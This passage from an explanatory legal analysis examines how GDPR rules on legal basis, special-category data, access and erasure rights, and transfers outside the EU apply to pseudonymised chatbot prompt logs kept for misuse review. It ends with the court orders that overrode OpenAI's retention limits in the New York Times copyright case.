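| One year for all prompts, an outside holder must agree | Probably not | The key can't rescue it |

If the provider relies on legitimate interests, Article 21 also lets Petra object on grounds relating to her situation. The provider must then stop using her data unless it can show compelling grounds that override hers. It will often have such grounds, since a stalker could otherwise opt out of monitoring by objecting. But a counselling patient with no flags has a stronger case than someone whose account is under investigation, so the provider has to assess each objection individually.

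### What the guidelines on illegal content add

Article 7 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) protects online intermediaries that voluntarily look for illegal content. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), final since September, cover the personal data involved. According to the EDPB's consultation report (2026), the final text acknowledges that detecting illegal content often requires personal data and includes a new paragraph clarifying the legal basis for voluntary searches. BCLP's *The EU Digital Services Act through a GDPR lens*, written about the draft, explains that providers will usually have to rely on legitimate interests because no law obliges them to search.

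This helps a provider, but it doesn't justify a whole prompt log. Illegal content is a narrower category than content that breaches a company's usage rules. Petra's question is probably not illegal content, even if acting on the answer would be a crime. How far the DSA covers a conversation between one person and a model is also debatable. ODO 24's *DSA and GDPR* notes that the interest is justified particularly where users may share the content publicly, so the interest is weaker for a private chat.

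The guidelines also cover mistakes. BCLP points to the concern that even a low error rate produces many errors on a large platform, as in the earlier example of a million accounts, and that wrongful suspensions harm people.

With masking, software can suspend U-4471 without anyone learning a name, but Article 22 still restricts decisions that software takes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A suspension could be significant for a developer whose business depends on the model, though it may not be for Petra, who uses the chatbot at home. The final guidelines treat content moderation as a matter of substantial public interest and recognise the DSA's safeguards for the people affected. A provider that bans someone only for breaking its own rules has a weaker claim to an exception on that ground, so it should have a person confirm serious bans.

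### Health and other special category data

Suppose Petra adds that she has been taking antidepressants since the divorce. Article 9 prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and several other subjects unless one of its exceptions applies. Legitimate interest isn't one of them, so a provider that passes the Article 6(1)(f) test may still have no right to keep this sentence.

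| Exception | Would it cover an ordinary prompt log? |
|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Only for the user's own data, and she can withdraw it |
| Data the person has manifestly made public | No, a private chat is not public |
| Vital interests | Only in an emergency, when the person can't consent |
| Legal claims | For disputed or reported cases, not for everyone's prompts |
| Substantial public interest | Only with a basis in EU or national law |

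The last exception looks the most promising, but a provider would still need a law that covers its monitoring and protects the people concerned. The EDPB's description of content moderation gives a little support for using this exception, but that description concerns automated decisions.

Providers can also argue that they don't want this data and receive it only by accident. One respondent told the EDPB that applying Article 9 to incidental data could hinder the protection of users and the removal of illegal content. The CJEU's 2019 judgment in *GC and Others v CNIL* offers some support for this. The court held that the prohibition applied to search engines, but only within their responsibilities, powers and capabilities, so a search engine did not have to check every page in advance.

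In the *Meta Platforms* case, however, the CJEU held that the prohibition applies to a mixed set of data if an operator collects it as a whole and it contains even one sensitive item. A prompt log is much closer to this than a search index, because the provider collects the text itself and knows that people discuss their health with chatbots. Relying on the incidental-data argument is therefore risky, although the argument is defensible.

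The contracts with business customers mostly avoid the issue of special-category data. Anthropic lists the special categories involved as "None". OpenAI intends no transfer of sensitive data unless a user includes it "unexpectedly". Users of a counselling app can be expected to include such data, so the company behind the app should not accept either wording without changes.

Pseudonymisation doesn't lift the prohibition, since Petra's illness is still health data when "U-4471" replaces her name in the record. It can reduce the harm, though. Software could replace the mention of antidepressants with "[health detail]" and reveal the original text only when the suspected misuse makes it relevant. The provider should also avoid classifiers that label accounts by illness or religion, because it would then be deliberately collecting data that it otherwise receives incidentally.

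Article 10 sets similar limits on data about criminal convictions and offences. A confirmed finding such as "U-4471 attempted to stalk a former partner" may fall under it, so the provider should record which rule the user broke and avoid declaring her guilty of a crime.

### Purposes, time limits, impact assessments and notices

A provider that stores prompts to detect misuse can't later use them for any purpose it likes. An archived version of Anthropic's privacy policy shows how a purpose can widen. It excluded chats from model training, with exceptions that included conversations flagged for safety review, which Anthropic could use to improve detection, including by training models for its safety team. Training a better stalking classifier on a flagged conversation is close to the original purpose, but training a general model on it is not. The provider should list these uses separately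 and decide which of them it may use the pseudonymised text for.

Each part of the log also needs its own time limit. Neither OpenAI's exception to its 30-day limit nor Anthropic's clause on harmful use has an end date. An open-ended exception needs a regular review, for example every 90 days, and a named person who has to justify each extension.

Article 35 requires an impact assessment where processing is likely to create a high risk. A large prompt log almost certainly qualifies, because it combines monitoring with sensitive data. Mondaq's *Layered approach needed for compliance* reports that, according to the EDPB's draft on the DSA, voluntary detection might require an assessment because of systematic monitoring and automated decisions. The EDPB considers an assessment likely to be mandatory for very large platforms that identify systemic risks.

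The assessment has to describe the processing, test its necessity, and set out the risks and the measures against them. For a pseudonymised log, the provider should include the results of the attacks on the treated text, how many innocent people it expects to unmask, and what happens if a key holder is dishonest or unavailable. If a high risk remains despite the measures, Article 36 requires the provider to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing.

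A business customer that is the controller has to write this assessment with less information. Both companies promise reasonable help, but OpenAI limits audits to one a year and, where the law permits, may offer a summary of its own audit reports instead. The customer may not learn the classifier's error rate this way, so it should ask for the rate before signing.

The provider should tell users about the log when they start typing. The notice has to cover the purposes, legitimate interests, storage period, recipients and any transfers abroad. As *EDPS v SRB* showed, the provider must mention an outside review company even if that company can't identify anyone. It should mention a trustee too. A useful notice would be short: "If our software flags a conversation, a reviewer may read it without seeing your account details. An independent body must approve any request to identify you."

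OpenAI requires business customers to warrant that they have given all necessary notices. If the insurer's notice covers the office assistant but not the provider's monitoring, Petra may first learn of the monitoring in a meeting with her manager.

Jonas is harder to inform. Article 14 applies to people whose data a controller gets from somebody else, but it excuses the controller from contacting them if this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The EDPB's draft on web scraping takes the same approach to people whose data a company collects from websites. Tracing everyone named in a prompt would require a provider to identify far more people than misuse review does. The provider should explain on a public page that prompts may mention people who don't use the service.

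### Access and erasure requests

Suppose Petra asks for everything about her in the monitoring log. Article 15 gives her a right to a copy and to information such as the purposes and recipients. Can the provider reply that it knows only U-4471 and can't tell who that is?

Under Article 11, controllers whose purposes do not require them to identify anyone need not keep or obtain extra information just to comply with the GDPR. If such a controller can also demonstrate that it cannot identify the person, most individual rights, including access and erasure, do not apply unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible.

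A provider with a reversible log fails the first condition because it keeps a key for misuse reviews, which sometimes require an identity. It would also fail the second, because it can't demonstrate that it is unable to identify Petra while it can use the key or call on someone else to use it. A provider whose trustee has the right to refuse has a better argument, but it would be odd if the provider could obtain her name to report her but not to answer her.

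In practice it doesn't need to reverse her pseudonym. If she makes the request while logged in, the module that creates the pseudonyms can compute U-4471 from her account, and software can send her the matching records. The re-identification key stays locked, and no reviewer learns her name.

| Who asks | How could the provider find the records? | Does Article 11 excuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Petra, from her account | Compute her pseudonym | No |
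| Petra, after the provider has deleted her account and the keys | Use details she supplies, such as a case number | Possibly, if those details don't identify the record |
| User 52 of another firm's app | Ask the firm to confirm the number | Probably, until someone links the number to the person |
| Jonas, who has no account | Search the text for his name | In part |

The provider normally has a month to reply, and by then it may have deleted the records Petra asked for, which it keeps for only 30 days. It should therefore set aside a copy on the day the request arrives.

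Someone may also impersonate her. Jonas might know her password and request the log to find out where she has gone. If the provider has reasonable doubts about who is asking, Article 12 lets it ask for more information. The provider could send a warning to her registered email address and wait a few days before releasing anything, but that wouldn't help if Jonas also reads her email.

His own request would be the most difficult. A search for his name could return prompts about several men who share it. The provider doesn't have to build a register of everyone its users mention just to answer him. Even if he supplies enough detail to identify a record, giving him a copy must not harm the rights of others. Showing him Petra's questions about protection orders could endanger her, and even confirming that a record exists might tell him who wrote it.

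If Petra requests erasure, the provider has to delete the text as well as the row that links it to her. It may keep a flagged record that it needs for a legal claim, such as a dispute over a ban. Without such a reason, it shouldn't make her wait for the automatic deletion.

### Sending prompts outside the EU

Access from another country counts as a transfer, even if the provider stores the log in Frankfurt. If a reviewer in San Francisco opens Petra's prompt, the provider needs a legal ground for transferring it to the United States.

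OpenAI's contract uses two legal mechanisms for transferring personal data outside the European Economic Area. One is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. The other is the Commission's standard contractual clauses, which bind the recipient to protect the data. Because the clauses can't bind an intelligence agency, the CJEU's 2020 *Schrems II* judgment required companies that use them to examine the destination country's laws and add safeguards where necessary.

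The EDPB's Recommendations 01/2020, finalised in June 2021, describe which safeguards protect data from excessive government access. Two of the examples apply to the two stages of handling a prompt.

Pseudonymised data can be safe to send if nobody can attribute it to a person or single anyone out without the additional information. The exporter must keep control of that information, and it must stay in the EU or somewhere with equivalent protection. The exporter must also show that foreign authorities couldn't identify anyone by combining the data they receive with information they may already have.

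In the other example, a cloud company needs the data in readable form, and the EDPB could not think of an effective technical measure. Encryption in transit doesn't help, because the company has to decrypt the data to work on it, and the authorities can then demand the readable data.

Generating an answer falls under the second example, because the model needs Petra's question in readable form. Later review could fall under the first if the provider generated answers in Europe, kept the key there, and sent American reviewers only the treated text. But the treated text would have to prevent an intelligence agency from identifying her, and a record that mentions the bakery would not meet that standard. It is much higher than preventing identification by a reviewer on a locked workstation.

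The key holder's location also matters. If the provider's Irish subsidiary has the key, a US court might order the American parent company to obtain it. An independent European trustee gives better protection. If the key is split so that any two of three holders can use it together, no more than one holder should be within reach of US orders.

OpenAI's European option keeps prompts and runs the model in the region, at a 10% surcharge for eligible models released since 5 March 2026. This avoids part of the problem, but account details may still leave the region, whereas the first example requires identities to stay in Europe and lets only the treated text go abroad.

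Since July 2023, European companies have been able to send data to certified American companies under an adequacy decision, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, without adding safeguards of this kind. The General Court dismissed a challenge to it by Philippe Latombe, a French politician, in September 2025, and he appealed to the CJEU that October. The CJEU struck down the framework's two predecessors, in 2015 and 2020. Before relying on the decision, a provider should check that it is still in force and that the recipient is certified. The provider should also have a plan in case the decision is struck down. Keeping the key in Europe from the start would make that plan easier to carry out.

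### How a court overrode OpenAI's retention limits

A court order can override a deletion schedule, as happened in the copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. For more than four months, users could not count on their deleted chats being erased. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already set aside.

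The publishers also wanted to search conversations for copies of their articles. They had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats. It argued that 99.99% had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000. But Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce the full sample after removing identifying details, and refused in December to reconsider. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in January 2026.

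Wang considered users' privacy and relied on three protections: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of stored chats, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a court order restricted how the publishers' side could use it. These protections reduce the risk to users, but de-identified chats can still identify their authors.

A provider subject to the GDPR can't rely on such an order alone as its legal basis, because the "legal obligation" in Article 6(1)(c) has to come from EU or member state law. Under Article 48, an order from a court outside the EU is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement. Other grounds for transferring the data may still apply, such as necessity for legal claims. The provider would have to justify the longer storage separately, probably as a legitimate interest, and ask the court to limit what it must keep.

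Pseudonymisation wouldn't have prevented either order, because the publishers wanted the text, not the names. But it could have limited the damage, since a provider with pseudonymised records could offer those first. If its keys had expired before the order arrived, nobody could use them to link the older chats to accounts.

Deleting data also carries a risk. In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI rejected the accusations and cited the protection of its users (24matins, *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*, 2026). In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government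 included, against New York Times*, 2026). A provider should write down its deletion schedule before any dispute begins and record each suspension, so that it can show a court that a 30-day deletion was routine.
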